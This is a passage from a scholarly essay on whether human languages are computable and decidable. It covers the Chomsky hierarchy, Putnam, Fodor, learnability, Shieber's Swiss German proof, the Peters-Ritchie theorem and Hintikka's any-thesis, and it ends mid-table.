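A finite description does not guarantee computability. "The machine-and-input pairs that never halt" is a finite description of a set that no Turing machine can list. The further requirement that a grammar be explicit rules out such descriptions. Chomsky complained in the 1960s that traditional grammars relied on the reader's intelligence to fill in what they left out, and so took for granted the knowledge they should have explained. If anybody can follow a grammar's rules without insight, the rules amount to an effective method, and by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can follow them too. This is the closest early generative grammar comes to an argument for computability, and it is a good reason for linguists to write computable grammars. But explicitness is a standard for theories, and a language might not have a theory that meets it.

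### The Chomsky hierarchy

The simplest grammars Chomsky considered in 1956 were finite-state grammars, which produce a sentence word by word as they move between a finite number of states. English has frames such as "if … then" and "either … or", which can contain sentences that have more such frames inside them. After m opening words, each "if" or "either", the grammar's state must determine which closing words are due and in what order. Each of the 2ᵐ possible openings requires a different sequence, so the grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states. Since m has no upper limit in English, no finite number of states is enough.

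Linguistics did not take its machines from the 1943 paper. Kleene had shown that McCulloch-Pitts nets have the same power as finite automata, so Chomsky's result, one of the field's first theorems, also means that no such net without a tape can generate exactly the sentences of English.

Chomsky turned next to phrase-structure grammars. A small one, with NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, has the rules Sentence → NP VP, VP → Verb NP, NP → the man, NP → the book, and Verb → took. It generates "the man took the book" and shows how the words group into phrases. Adding the rule Sentence → if Sentence then Sentence allows nested conditionals, because each use of the rule adds an "if" together with its "then".

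In *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), Chomsky studied a series of restrictions on grammar rules, which led to the four levels now called the Chomsky hierarchy. A course page titled *The Chomsky Hierarchy* pairs each level with a type of machine. In the grammars below, capitals are auxiliary symbols, S is the starting symbol, and lowercase letters stand for words.

| Level | What a rule may do | Small grammar | What it generates | Matching machine |
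|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Replace one auxiliary symbol with a word, or with a word followed by one auxiliary symbol | S → aS; S → a | a, aa, aaa, … | Finite automaton |
| Context-free | Replace one auxiliary symbol with any non-empty string | S → aSb; S → ab | ab, aabb, aaabbb, … | Pushdown automaton |
| Context-sensitive | Replace a string with one at least as long | S → aSBC; S → aBC; CB → BC; aB → ab; bB → bb; bC → bc; cC → cc | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, … | Linear-bounded automaton |
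| Unrestricted | Replace any string with any other, or erase it | S → LaR; L → LD; Da → aaD; DR → R; L → nothing; R → nothing | a, aa, aaaa, aaaaaaaa, … | Turing machine |

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, and it can read and change only the top of the stack. To check aabb, it adds a mark to the stack for each a and removes one for each b. A linear-bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape that holds its input. It can check aabbcc by crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass.

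In the unrestricted grammar, each D moves right through the row of a's, doubling it, and then disappears at R. (This particular set also has a context-sensitive grammar. A set that needs the top level, such as the halting cases, takes many more rules.) On the three lower levels no rule shortens a string, so a derivation of a ten-word sentence never passes through a string longer than ten symbols, and a machine can check every possibility. On the top level, rules can erase symbols, so a derivation can pass through strings of any length, and the machine's search may never end.

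Each level of the hierarchy includes everything on the levels below it, and the Turing machine is at the top. Chomsky's abstract describes restrictions that "limit grammars first to Turing machines" and then to weaker devices. Lea (1966) called the power of a Turing machine the broadest of interest in mathematical linguistics, because Turing machines correspond to all effectively computable functions. This correspondence explains why a linguist couldn't write down a usable grammar of a more powerful kind. Neither the hierarchy nor Lea's remark settles whether a natural language might need one.

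### Why a grammar is not an algorithm

Pullum objects to the common description of generative grammars as algorithms. An algorithm turns an input into an output by a sequence of steps, but a grammar takes no input. At many points in a derivation several rules apply, and nothing in the grammar determines which to use. Some derivations get stuck and produce no sentence. The grammar only defines the set of strings that its rules can build.

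Different algorithms can use the same grammar to list every sentence it generates, look for a derivation of a given sentence, or choose something to say. Chomsky noted in 1959 that the word "generate" had misled people into thinking that a grammar models the speaker rather than the hearer, when it is neutral between the two. A correct grammar of English would show that a Turing machine can list the language's sentences, but it would not show what speakers do when they talk.

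### The productivity argument

The usual argument that speakers have rules in their heads starts from the fact that people produce and understand sentences they have never met before. There is no longest sentence, so the number of possible sentences is unlimited, and a finite brain can't store them all. A speaker's knowledge must therefore consist of a finite set of rules, some of which can apply to their own results.

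Nobody can follow fifty nested "if … then" frames, so linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it within the limits of memory and attention (performance). The argument is about competence, and it needs the idealisation that sentences have no maximum length. In 1956 Chomsky said that linguists assume this "for the purpose of simplifying the description", since a grammar without repeatable rules would be little better than a list. By 2000 he was treating unboundedness as a discovery about the human language faculty, and as its most elementary property.

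A more modest version of the argument doesn't require infinitely many sentences, only far too many to memorise. But it applies equally well to chess, which has around 10¹²⁰ possible forty-move games, so it isn't specific to language.

Neither version establishes computability, though, because the step from the finite size of the brain to mechanical rules needs something like the Deutsch-Wolfram hypothesis about physical systems.

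### Turing's case for thinking machines

The second line of thought began with Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator, communicating only in writing, tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing argued that a single digital computer, given enough memory and a suitable program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. So if any machine of that kind could play the game well, a digital computer could too.

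Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because it varies continuously, but he argued that the interrogator in the imitation game could not exploit the difference. If a continuous calculating machine gave slightly varying answers when asked for π, a digital computer could choose at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator could not easily tell the two machines apart. This argument for computability does not rely on McCulloch and Pitts, whom Turing does not cite. But it works by analogy, and he did not show that a digital computer can approximate a brain as easily as it can approximate a device for calculating π.

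Turing did not expect programmers to write down every rule of human conduct. Zhang (2022), in *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, highlights Turing's proposal that a machine could learn from rewards and punishments.

### Putnam's machine states

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam drew on McCulloch and Pitts. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traces the connection to a 1958 paper by Paul Oppenheim and Putnam. They wrote that Turing's work "naturally suggests" asking whether a network of neurons could form a Turing machine, and cited McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theory as a way of reducing mental phenomena to the activity of cells. In 1961 Putnam said that "many considerations" favoured a Turing machine with random elements as a model of the brain, but didn't say what they were. He returned to the subject in 1964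 and mentioned McCulloch and Pitts.

A logician describes a Turing machine by its table of states, while an engineer describes its physical parts. Machines with quite different parts can share the same table. In 1960 Putnam compared mental states to the states in the table and brain states to the states of the hardware. He used the comparison only to argue that the mind-body problem was a verbal one, and he denied that it meant people were machines.

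Putnam turned the comparison into a theory of mind in a 1962 lecture and developed it in *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published under another title in 1967. He proposes that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other states. His main argument is that anyone who identifies pain with a physical and chemical state of the brain must find one state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. The same must hold for every other mental state, so the identification fails if hunger has one chemical basis in a mammal and another in an octopus. Functional states avoid this difficulty because we already recognise hunger in different species by how it relates to eating and being satisfied.

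The argument supports functionalism, the view that a mental state's role defines it, but does not show that the role is computational. Putnam's hypothesis says that every organism capable of feeling pain is a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that its table gives probabilities for the next state and it has sensory inputs and motor outputs instead of a tape. But he adds that this condition is "empty", since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. A coarse enough description will fit any system, including one whose finer behaviour no Turing machine could reproduce. Calling an organism a probabilistic automaton therefore provides no evidence that its mind is computable.

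Putnam had earlier thought it "somewhat unlikely" that the mind or brain was a Turing machine, because its transitions were probably governed by chance and involved delays. But he added that a Turing machine could simulate such a system as closely as one liked. Piccinini points out that Putnam neither defended this claim nor cited anyone who had. Putnam later acknowledged that Turing's model of the mind might prove wrong, or "more empty than it seems", but still considered it a great contribution.

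### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor, a student of Putnam's, applied the idea to psychological explanation. In 1965 he compared a psychologist to someone explaining an engine, who can say that it needs something to lift its valves before finding out that a camshaft lifts them. In another engine, a different part might do this. Psychologists can likewise describe what a mental process does and leave its physical basis for later. Piccinini objects to the further assumption that every such description describes computing, since an engine has valve lifters but computes nothing. Fodor later complained that philosophers had confused functionalism with computational psychology, citing one of his own 1968 works as an example.

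Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* argues more directly that the only remotely plausible theories of how people decide, perceive and learn treat these processes as computations. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to compare possible actions and their likely results, so they need a way to represent them. Computation needs symbols to work on, so there must be an inner system of symbols, which he calls the language of thought. It can't be English or any other natural language, because animals and infants make choices and learn without one.

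Fodor also argues from how children learn words. To learn "dog", on his account, a child must form and test a hypothesis about which things the word applies to, so the child must already be able to represent dogs. If that ability came from another learned language, the same problem would arise for that language, so Fodor concludes that the inner language is innate. He compares it to a computer's machine language, which works because of how engineers built the hardware and needs no further language to explain it. Critics have found it hard to accept that people are born able to represent everything they could ever learn a word for.

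The productivity argument also applies to thoughts. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, which suggests that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that rules can recombine. Such a language of thought resembles Post's strings more than McCulloch's psychons. A psychon, the firing of a single neuron, may correspond to a complicated proposition, but it has no parts for a rule to rearrange.

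Fodor argued for computation, whereas Chomsky had mostly adopted it along with his tools and Putnam had made it an empty condition. But Fodor's argument depends on computational psychology having no serious rivals. It gives psychologists a reason to pursue computational theories, and a weaker reason to think that everything in the mind is computable, a claim Fodor himself came to doubt.

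## Whether the grammatical sentences form a decidable set

A Turing machine can list the sentences generated by any grammar in Post's style, but there may be no machine that can decide whether a given string is one of them. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several philosophers and linguists argued on general grounds that the set of sentences in a human language must be decidable. They appealed to communication, speakers' judgements and children's learning, but all these arguments are weaker than the evidence from the constructions in real languages.

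### Communication and Bar-Hillel's procedure

Alonzo Church argued in a 1956 textbook that any system people use to communicate must have a decidable set of sentences, because a hearer with no sure way to tell whether an utterance is a sentence can't be sure that the speaker has asserted anything. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who worked on machine translation, wrote in *Decision Procedures for Structure in Natural Languages* (1959) that he was not convinced. He thought the prospects for fully automatic translation were dimmer if English had no decision procedure.

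He does not spell out an objection, but a fairly simple one is available. If the sentences of a language are enumerable but not decidable, a hearer can still confirm any genuine sentence by searching for long enough. Her search could run forever only on a non-sentence, which a speaker who wants to be understood has little reason to utter. Communication does require hearers to quickly recognise the sentences people actually use, but decidability does not guarantee this, since a decision procedure could take a century per sentence.

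Bar-Hillel did have a decision procedure for phrase-structure grammars. It assigns every word to one or more categories. *John* belongs to the category n, for nominals, and s stands for a complete sentence. *Slept* belongs to n\s, so it combines with an n on its left to make an s. *Soundly* combines with an n\s on its left to make another n\s. To test *John slept soundly*, one writes the three categories in a row and replaces adjacent categories that combine with the category they make. *Slept* and *soundly* make an n\s, which combines with *John* to make an s, so the string is a sentence. Every replacement shortens the row, so the number of ways to proceed is finite. If none of them ends in a single s, the string is not a sentence.

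When he tried *Paul thought that John slept soundly*, a short list of categories gave 24 possible rows, and he was surprised to get two structures. In one, *that John* is a phrase, as in "that John, not this one". The method soon becomes impractical for longer sentences, since a twenty-word sentence with four categories per word has 4²⁰ possible rows, about a trillion.

A more serious problem is that the procedure works only if words that belong together are next to each other. In *He looked it up*, the word *it* separates *looked* from *up*. If *up* could combine with a finished sentence, the procedure would also accept *He went home up*. Chomsky's solution was to add transformations, rules that rearrange a sentence after phrase-structure rules have built it. Whether English has a decision procedure then depends on what transformations can do, and Bar-Hillel thought it was too early to say.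 Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie later proved that the transformational grammars of the 1960s could generate every recursively enumerable set, so having such a grammar does not guarantee that a language is decidable.

### What speakers can classify

Putnam argued in 1961 that speakers can classify sentences they have never met before, so they presumably have a method for doing it, and by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can follow the same method. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt defends a related argument in *On Learnability* (1979), a reply to two critics. He says that speakers are about as capable of judging that a string is not a sentence as of judging that it is. So if we suppose that an ideal speaker can recognise every sentence, we should suppose that she can recognise every non-sentence too. The language would then be decidable, because a set is decidable when both it and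 its complement are enumerable.

The philosopher Robert Matthews replied in 1979 that speakers may have no such method. Part of his evidence, which Kornai quotes, is that judgements depend on the order of presentation. People typically reject *the canoe floated down the river sank* when they see it first, but accept it after reading *the man thrown down the stairs died*, which has the same structure. A procedure for deciding membership would give the same answer both times. Matthews thought that speakers use "a battery of heuristic strategies", rules of thumb that usually work. He added that they might also have a decision procedure, but that we need not assume one to explain the evidence.

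Understanding doesn't require a decision procedure either, since a hearer only has to find the structure of strings that have one. Matthews concluded only that the usual reasons for believing English decidable were inconclusive, not that English is undecidable.

Kornai answers that the order effect is a fault in the test that experimenters can remove by shuffling the sentences and adding unrelated ones. He also argues that rules of thumb are procedures, so the Church-Turing thesis covers them. He treats a well-designed experiment as an algorithm that consults a human at certain steps. Since a machine that consults a human can do no more than one that consults another Turing machine, he concludes that natural languages must be decidable. But a person reporting a hunch about a sentence may not be following an effective method, so Kornai needs the stronger Deutsch-Wolfram hypothesis about physical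 systems.

Even if that hypothesis is true, it may show only that the wrong set is decidable. A machine that simulated a speaker could work out which strings she would accept. Because her attention span and lifetime are limited, she will accept only finitely many, and every finite set is decidable. The interesting question is whether the infinite set defined by her grammar is decidable, and her judgments don't always match that set.

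### Where judgements fail

Garden-path sentences, such as the one about the canoe, lead readers to misparse them. The best-known example is *The horse raced past the barn fell*, which means "the horse that was raced past the barn fell". In *Intuition and Decidability in Grammar and Number Theory*, Pullum compares it with *The car driven past the barn crashed*, which has the same structure but causes no trouble because *driven* can't be mistaken for the main verb.

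Other sentences fail because one clause interrupts another. People accept *Everybody whom everybody left departed* but generally reject *Everybody everybody left left*, although the two mean the same thing. With deeper centre-embedding, speakers lose count of the verbs. Kornai cites experiments from the 1960s in which speakers reacted the same way to *the boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed* and to a version with *cursed* added at the end, although the added verb is one too many. Chomsky counted the shorter string as grammatical but unacceptable and the longer one as ungrammatical. Kornai thinks a grammar need not cover such nesting at all.

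Speakers are much less reliable about general patterns than about single sentences. Pullum asks whether any English sentence contains the same preposition three times in a row, where that preposition requires a noun phrase complement. After forty years of work on English syntax, he would have guessed not, but a correspondent, Wells Hansen, sent him a sentence containing *at at at*. A similar one is *The minister was laughed at at at least three dinners*. The first *at* belongs to *laughed at*, the second introduces the place, and the third is part of *at least*. Chomsky made the same kind of mistake at a conference, where he said that *perform* can't take a mass noun such as *labor* and that he knew this because he was a native speaker. A questioner suggested *perform magic*, and he withdrew the generalisation.

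Decidability is a claim about every possible string, so no speaker can judge it by intuition. A decision procedure for sentences also would not answer every general question about English. If English has a context-free grammar, an algorithm given that grammar can determine whether any English sentence contains *of of of*, in time proportional to the cube of the input's length. But Pullum points out that no general method can answer some other questions about context-free grammars, such as whether two of them generate any sentence in common. For unrestricted grammars, no general method can answer even the question about *of of of*.

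Grammaticality may also come in degrees. Levelt (2008), in *What has become of formal grammars in linguistics and psycholinguistics?*, describes experiments by the linguist Joan Bresnan on sentences like *the dealer pushes someone the pot*, which linguists usually mark as ungrammatical. A statistical model built from a large text collection predicted contexts where this wording would be more likely than the standard one, and people's ratings of naturalness followed the model's predictions. If grammaticality is a matter of degree, the question becomes whether a Turing machine could compute the degree. This question makes sense for one speaker, but combining the judgments of several speakers is harder. Kornai imagines three people who rank sentences a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. A majority then prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so the majority's preferences don't give the community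 a consistent ranking.

### Learnability

In a 1974 textbook, Levelt wrote that "a non-decidable language is unlearnable", relying on a model of learning that E. Mark Gold had published in 1967. Gold's learner receives strings one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if its guesses settle on a correct grammar after finitely many strings. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds with every language in it. The class of all recursively enumerable languages is not learnable in this model, even if an informant labels each string as grammatical or not.

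The linguist Howard Lasnik objected that a child acquires a grammar, not a set of sentences. If human biology allowed only one grammar, a child could acquire it easily whether its language was decidable or not. Levelt rightly answered that Gold's learner also guesses grammars, and that learning is trivial if there is only one to choose from. Chomsky's version of the objection is harder to dismiss. He suggested that people might be born with exactly 83 possible grammars, all of them for undecidable languages, in which case a child could easily choose the right one from a little data.

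Levelt replies that even two grammars would be too many for a child to choose between if their languages were enumerable but undecidable and overlapped, as human languages do. Suppose a child hears a sentence and finds that grammar A generates it. To check whether grammar B also generates it, she looks for a derivation in B. If there isn't one, her search may never end, and she can't rule B out.

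This prevents a child from learning by testing sentences against both grammars, but she could instead be born with the rule "assume language B until you hear this sentence, then switch to language A for good", where the sentence belongs to A and not to B. She will eventually hear it if her community speaks A, because Gold's model assumes that every sentence turns up sooner or later, and she will never hear it if her community speaks B. If one language contains the other, she starts with the smaller one and waits for a sentence found only in the larger. She always ends up with the right grammar and never has to show that a string is ungrammatical. For 83 grammars, she would need at most 83 × 82 = 6,806 such sentences. Nobody thinks that children are born knowing them, but the example shows that Chomsky was right to separate decidability from learnability.

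Decidability doesn't make a language easy to learn either. Kornai estimates that even if languages were finite-state, learning an arbitrary one of realistic size would take at least 10¹² questions about which strings belong to it, and a child can't ask more than a million in a lifetime. Children must therefore start with a narrower expectation of what languages are like, or learn from something besides strings. Levelt himself thought children match sentences with meanings.

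### Why theory cannot simply require decidability

A linguist might still want to build decidability into the definition of a possible grammar. Janssen, Kok and Meertens (1977), in *On Restrictions on Transformational Grammars Reducing the Generative Power*, prove that doing so would exclude some decidable language. Suppose a machine can list the permitted grammars G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, and a single method decides whether any grammar on the list generates a given sentence. Number the possible sentences too, and let H be the language that contains sentence i exactly when Gᵢ does not generate it. The method makes H decidable, but H differs from the language of each Gᵢ on sentence i, so no grammar on the list generates H.

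One can avoid this result by giving up the general method and asking only that every permitted language be decidable in fact. That is a much weaker condition. Consider the strings of a hundred digits that occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Like any finite set, this one is decidable, but nobody knows a method for telling whether an arbitrary hundred-digit string is in it. (Janssen and colleagues used strings of seven digits, which computers have since settled.)

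Any theory that supplies a decision method excludes some decidable languages, and it needs an empirical reason for excluding those and not others. Janssen and colleagues say such a restriction has to come from a new hypothesis about what natural languages are like.

### Swiss German

The obvious candidate was that all human languages are context-free, which would make them decidable in cubic time. By the early 1980s linguists had published several arguments against this, but Pullum and Gerald Gazdar showed in 1982 that every one of them failed. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, then gave one that worked. It concerns Swiss German subordinate clauses such as

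*mer d'chind em Hans es huus haend wele laa hälfe aastriiche*

Word for word, this is "we the children Hans the house have wanted let help paint", and it means "we have wanted to let the children help Hans paint the house". The objects come first and their verbs follow in the same order, so the links between objects and verbs cross. Each verb also determines the case of its object.

| Object | Case | Verb |
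|---|---|---|
| *d'chind* (the children) | accusative | *laa* (let) |
| *em Hans* (Hans) | dative | *hälfe* (help) |
| *es huus* (the house) | accusative | *aastriiche* (paint) |

If *de Hans*, the accusative form, replaces *em Hans*, speakers reject the clause and blame the case.

Shieber's proof uses four claims about Swiss German subordinate clauses. First, all the verbs can follow all the objects. Second, in some clauses of this kind, the accusative objects come before the dative ones and the verbs follow the same order. Third, the number of verbs that take the dative must equal the number of dative objects, and likewise for the accusative. Fourth, there is no grammatical limit on the number of verbs.

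Now consider only the Swiss German sentences that consist of "Jan says that we", any number of *d'chind*, any number of *em Hans*, *es huus haend wele*, any number of *laa*, any number of *hälfe*, and *aastriiche*, in that order. By the third claim, the grammatical sentences among these have as many *laa* as *d'chind* and as many *hälfe* as *em Hans*. If we write a, b, c and d for the four repeated items and ignore the fixed words, these grammatical sentences give every string of the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ and no others.

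No context-free grammar generates this set. Any sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains two short stretches, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated the same number of times to give another string in the language. If all four blocks are long, the two stretches fall within at most two neighbouring blocks. Repeating them might add a's and b's, for example, but not the matching c's and d's, so the counts no longer agree.

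The final step is needed because a context-free language can have parts that are not context-free. For example, the set of all strings of words is regular, and therefore context-free, but every language is part of it. However, the part of a context-free language that fits a regular pattern is always context-free, and relabelling the words doesn't change this. The pattern above is regular and the part of Swiss German that fits it is not context-free, so Swiss German isn't either. The other word orders that Swiss German allows don't matter, because the pattern excludes them.

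Dutch has the same crossing order but doesn't mark case on these noun phrases. The strings therefore show little more than that there are as many nouns as verbs, which a context-free grammar can handle (Kallmeyer and Bladier 2018, *Parsing Beyond CFG*).

For evidence, Shieber interviewed four speakers of the Zürich dialect separately about 62 clauses in shuffled order. They agreed on the vast majority, though he admits that this was not a controlled experiment. Speakers cannot confirm that the number of verbs is unlimited, since their judgements weaken when clauses go much deeper than three levels. If there were a limit, whether five verbs or a hundred, the construction would be context-free. Shieber rejects such a limit ("Down this path lies tyranny") because the same reasoning would make every language finite.

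In the same year, Kornai argued that languages are regular, partly because a brain made of McCulloch-Pitts neurons is a finite automaton. He also estimated that a speaker can always finish a grammatical sentence in at most four more words, chosen from about 10⁴ types, so an automaton for a human language would need no more than 10¹⁶ states. The argument from neurons has the same problems as the 1943 model. The disagreement over whether languages are regular doesn't affect decidability, because regular and context-free languages are both decidable, and Shieber notes that a machine can parse the Swiss German construction in time proportional to its length.

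### Mildly context-sensitive languages

The proof shows that context-free grammars are too weak for at least one human language, but not how much more power is enough. Context-sensitive grammars, the next level of the Chomsky hierarchy, generate only decidable languages but are hardly restrictive. Kobele points out in *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs* that for any recursively enumerable language there is a context-sensitive one with the same strings, each preceded by a 1 and by as many 0s as the number of steps a Turing machine needs to recognise the string.

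The computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed a level between the context-free and context-sensitive languages. A mildly context-sensitive class includes all the context-free languages, and its languages allow only a limited number of crossing patterns. The gaps between successive sentence lengths don't keep growing, as they do in the set a, aa, aaaa, aaaaaaaa and so on. A machine can recognise any sentence in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentence's length. The hypothesis is that every human language belongs to such a class.

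Multiple context-free grammars are one standard way to make this precise. A context-free rule builds a single continuous stretch of words, but these grammars let a phrase consist of a fixed number of separate pieces. Two pieces are enough for the Swiss German clauses. The derivation starts with the pair (*es huus*, *aastriiche*). One rule adds *em Hans* to the front of the first piece and *hälfe* to the front of the second. Another rule does the same with *d'chind* and *laa*. Applying each once in this order gives (*d'chind em Hans es huus*, *laa hälfe aastriiche*), and a last rule puts *mer* at the beginning and *haend wele* between the pieces. Every object enters together with its verb, so the cases match however long the clause becomes.

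The same example shows why these languages are decidable. A piece of a sentence is fixed by where it begins and ends, so a sentence of n words contains at most roughly n⁴ pairs of pieces. A machine can go through them from shortest to longest and record which ones the rules can build.

Joshi's own tree-adjoining grammars are somewhat weaker. They can insert one piece of structure into the middle of another, which turns *a man saw Mary* into *a man who teased Peter saw Mary* while keeping *man* as the subject of *saw*. Levelt writes that such grammars seem to have "just the right level of generative capacity". In the worst case, parsing time grows with the sixth power of sentence length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64. A twenty-word sentence would then take 64 million steps, multiplied by some constant.

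The condition on sentence lengths is not by itself evidence of decidability. Kobele shows how to encode any set of strings of 0s and 1s in a language that satisfies the condition. The language consists of each member of the set with 01 in front of it, plus every string that begins with 10. If the set is undecidable, so is the language, but its sentence lengths still have no gaps.

### Copies inside copies

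The most serious challenge that Kobele discusses comes from Yoruba, a language of Nigeria. A Yoruba speaker can say *rira adie ti Jimo ra adie ko da* (literally "buying chicken that Jimo buy chicken not good") to mean that the way Jimo bought the chicken wasn't good. The verb phrase appears twice, and the copies must match, so replacing one *adie* (chicken) with *nkan* (something) makes the sentence ungrammatical. The copied phrase can be long and can contain a relative clause.

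A multiple context-free grammar can copy a phrase once. But if the copied phrase can itself contain a phrase built by copying, each new level doubles the length. Kobele proves that Yoruba would then contain a pattern in which the number of occurrences of the word for "chicken" is always a power of two, and no multiple context-free grammar can generate that pattern. However, speakers don't accept sentences with even one copy inside another. English has a similar construction in *war or no war, I'm joining the army*, and hardly anybody can follow a sentence that puts one *X or no X* phrase inside another. Kobele finds these arguments less convincing than the Swiss German one.

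Even if the argument succeeds, it counts against only this hypothesis. Kobele's next candidate is the class of parallel multiple context-free grammars. These grammars allow repeated copying, but a machine can still recognise their sentences in polynomial time. The mildly context-sensitive hypothesis remains a hypothesis in 2026, and mathematics alone could not settle it, because it is a claim about all human languages, including those no linguist has described.

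### What finitely many sentences can show

Suppose linguists had a correct verdict on every English string of up to fifty words. At least two sets would agree with all these verdicts. The first contains only the strings judged grammatical, so it is finite and therefore decidable. The second also contains every longer string that encodes a Turing machine and an input on which it halts, so it is undecidable. The verdicts alone therefore can't establish whether English is decidable, and adding verdicts on longer strings wouldn't help, because two such sets can be constructed for any finite length limit.

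Linguists make more progress by looking for the simplest description of the data. Kobele gives the numbers 1024, 1048576 and 59049 as an analogy. Describing them as the tenth powers of 2, 4 and 3 is shorter than listing them, and the saving grows as more tenth powers are added. The rule also covers infinitely many numbers that nobody has observed. In the same way, a grammar with no limit on sentence length can be the best account of a finite body of evidence.

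By this standard the evidence favours decidability. Shieber found it a "mystery" that constructions beyond context-free power were so hard to find, and Pullum thinks that English is probably context-free. Swiss German needs only slightly more than context-free power, and even the disputed analysis of Yoruba leaves the language decidable. Linguists could have found a construction whose simplest description was an unrestricted grammar with no decision procedure, but these cases don't include one. Comparing grammars by simplicity can't show that a language has a grammar at all, however, and a language whose sentences no machine could list would have none.

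## Arguments that no Turing machine can list the sentences

If no Turing machine can list the sentences of English, English has no generative grammar. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka reached this conclusion in 1977 from the behaviour of the word *any*. In 1984 the American linguists D. Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal reached the same conclusion for every human language, because they believed that sentences can be infinitely long. Peters and Ritchie's earlier theorem, also about the limits of computation, concerns a type of grammar and gives no reason to doubt that a machine could list the sentences of English.

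### The Peters-Ritchie theorem

In the transformational grammar that Chomsky set out in 1965, phrase-structure rules (the base) first build a sentence's deep structure, and transformations then move, add or delete parts of it. The transformations apply in cycles, from the innermost clause outwards. If deletion were unlimited, a short sentence could come from a deep structure of any size, and a machine's search for that structure might never end. Chomsky therefore required deletions to be recoverable. *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie* (Stirk, 1990) states the condition this way: a transformation may delete an item only if an identical one remains or the item belongs to a designated set of symbols. The condition was supposed to guarantee that every grammar obeying it generates a decidable language.

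Peters and Ritchie proved in 1973 that it guarantees nothing of the sort. Their proof takes any unrestricted grammar, whose rules may shorten a string, and turns it into a transformational grammar for the same sentences. The small unrestricted grammar described earlier, which generates rows of a's that double in length, will do as an example. Its symbol D doubles the row and then disappears by the rule DR → R. This rule loses one symbol, so the proof pads it with a blank, B:

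DR → RB

In the same way, the rules that erase L and R become L → B and R → B. The padded grammar can then produce

S ⇒ LaR ⇒ LDaR ⇒ LaaDR ⇒ LaaRB ⇒ BaaRB ⇒ BaaBB ⇒ aBaBB ⇒ aaBBB

The last two steps use extra rules that let a B change places with the symbol to its right. The derivation ends with the sentence aa followed by three B's, one for each symbol that the original grammar would have lost. Other grammars also need these rules earlier in the derivation, because a B can come between two symbols that a later rule requires side by side. Since no padded rule shortens a string, the new grammar is context-sensitive, and it can serve as the base of a transformational grammar.

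The derivation must still delete the B's. One application of a transformation can't delete an unlimited number of symbols, but the transformation can apply once in every clause. In Stirk's version of the proof, the base wraps the sentence in extra clauses, each with a marker at its end, and changes all the B's and markers into an ordinary symbol b. If the numbers of B's and markers differ, some are left over and the derivation doesn't count. Three B's need three extra clauses, so there are three b's in the innermost clause and one more at the end of each outer clause. The transformation deletes two b's from the end of a clause. This obeys Chomsky's condition because one deletion counts as removing a duplicate and the other as removing a designated symbol.

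| Clause | String when the cycle reaches it | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost | aabbb | aab |
| Second | aabb | aa |
| Third | aab | aab (there is no pair to delete) |
| Outermost | aabb | aa |

Only aa remains. The construction works for every unrestricted grammar, including one that generates the halting cases, so some transformational grammars that obey the condition generate undecidable languages.

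Perrault explains in *On the Mathematical Properties of Linguistic Theories* (1984) that the context-free bases most linguists used do not prevent the problem. Peters and Ritchie had shown in 1971 that transformations can imitate a Turing machine, one step per cycle, with a final filter to throw out the derivations that go wrong. Some linguists had proposed that all human languages share one base grammar, but this result made the proposal empirically empty, because a single base is enough for any set of strings that a Turing machine can list.

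The proof does not show that English is undecidable. Its grammars are artificial, although Stirk rightly says that this is no defence of the condition on deletion, which was meant to cover every grammar that obeyed it. A correct grammar of English might still be one of the many transformational grammars that generate decidable languages, just as many programs finish even though ordinary programming languages allow endless loops. But the theorem damaged the theory's claim to explain anything about human languages. A linguist who says only that every language has a transformational grammar of this kind rules out just the sets that no machine can list.

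The trouble comes from deletions that leave a sentence much smaller than its deep structure, and several researchers found ways to prevent it. According to Perrault, Petrick had already shown in 1965 that, with a suitable base, a language is decidable if every clause ends up longer than the clauses inside it. Myhill found that each clause need only be at least as long as those inside it. Rounds then proved in 1975 that a machine can recognise the sentences of such a language in exponential time, and that every language recognisable in exponential time has a grammar that meets this condition. The restriction therefore guarantees that the language is decidable, but not that anyone could parse it in practice.

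By the 1980s Chomsky's followers had replaced most deletions with traces, silent placeholders that remain in the finished structure. Berwick formalised such a theory and showed that the size of a sentence's structure is at most a constant multiple of the sentence's length. A machine then has only finitely many structures to check for each string, so the language is decidable. Perrault called the formalisation a radical simplification. It left out the machinery for passives, among other things, but he suspected that most of the missing parts could be restored without affecting the result.

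### Hintikka's any-thesis

*Any* and *every* both seem to mean "all", but they combine differently with the words around them. In *Theories of Truth and Learnable Languages* (1980), Hintikka explains the difference by priority. *Any* takes priority over negation, over words such as *can*, and over *if*, even when these are in a higher clause. *I don't know anything* therefore means that, for each thing, I don't know it, whereas *I don't know everything* means only that there is at least one thing I don't know.

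Hintikka's any-thesis, from the 1977 paper, is that *any* is grammatical only where replacing it with *every* would change the meaning. The table applies the thesis to several sentences. Hintikka himself marked two of them as ungrammatical (*John must pick any apple* and *If everyone loses, anyone loses*).

| Sentence | Meaning when *any* takes priority | Meaning with *every* | Verdict of the thesis |
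|---|---|---|---|
| *I don't know anything* | I know none of them | There is something I don't know | Grammatical |
| *Chris can win any match* | Each match is one Chris could win | Chris could win them all | Grammatical |
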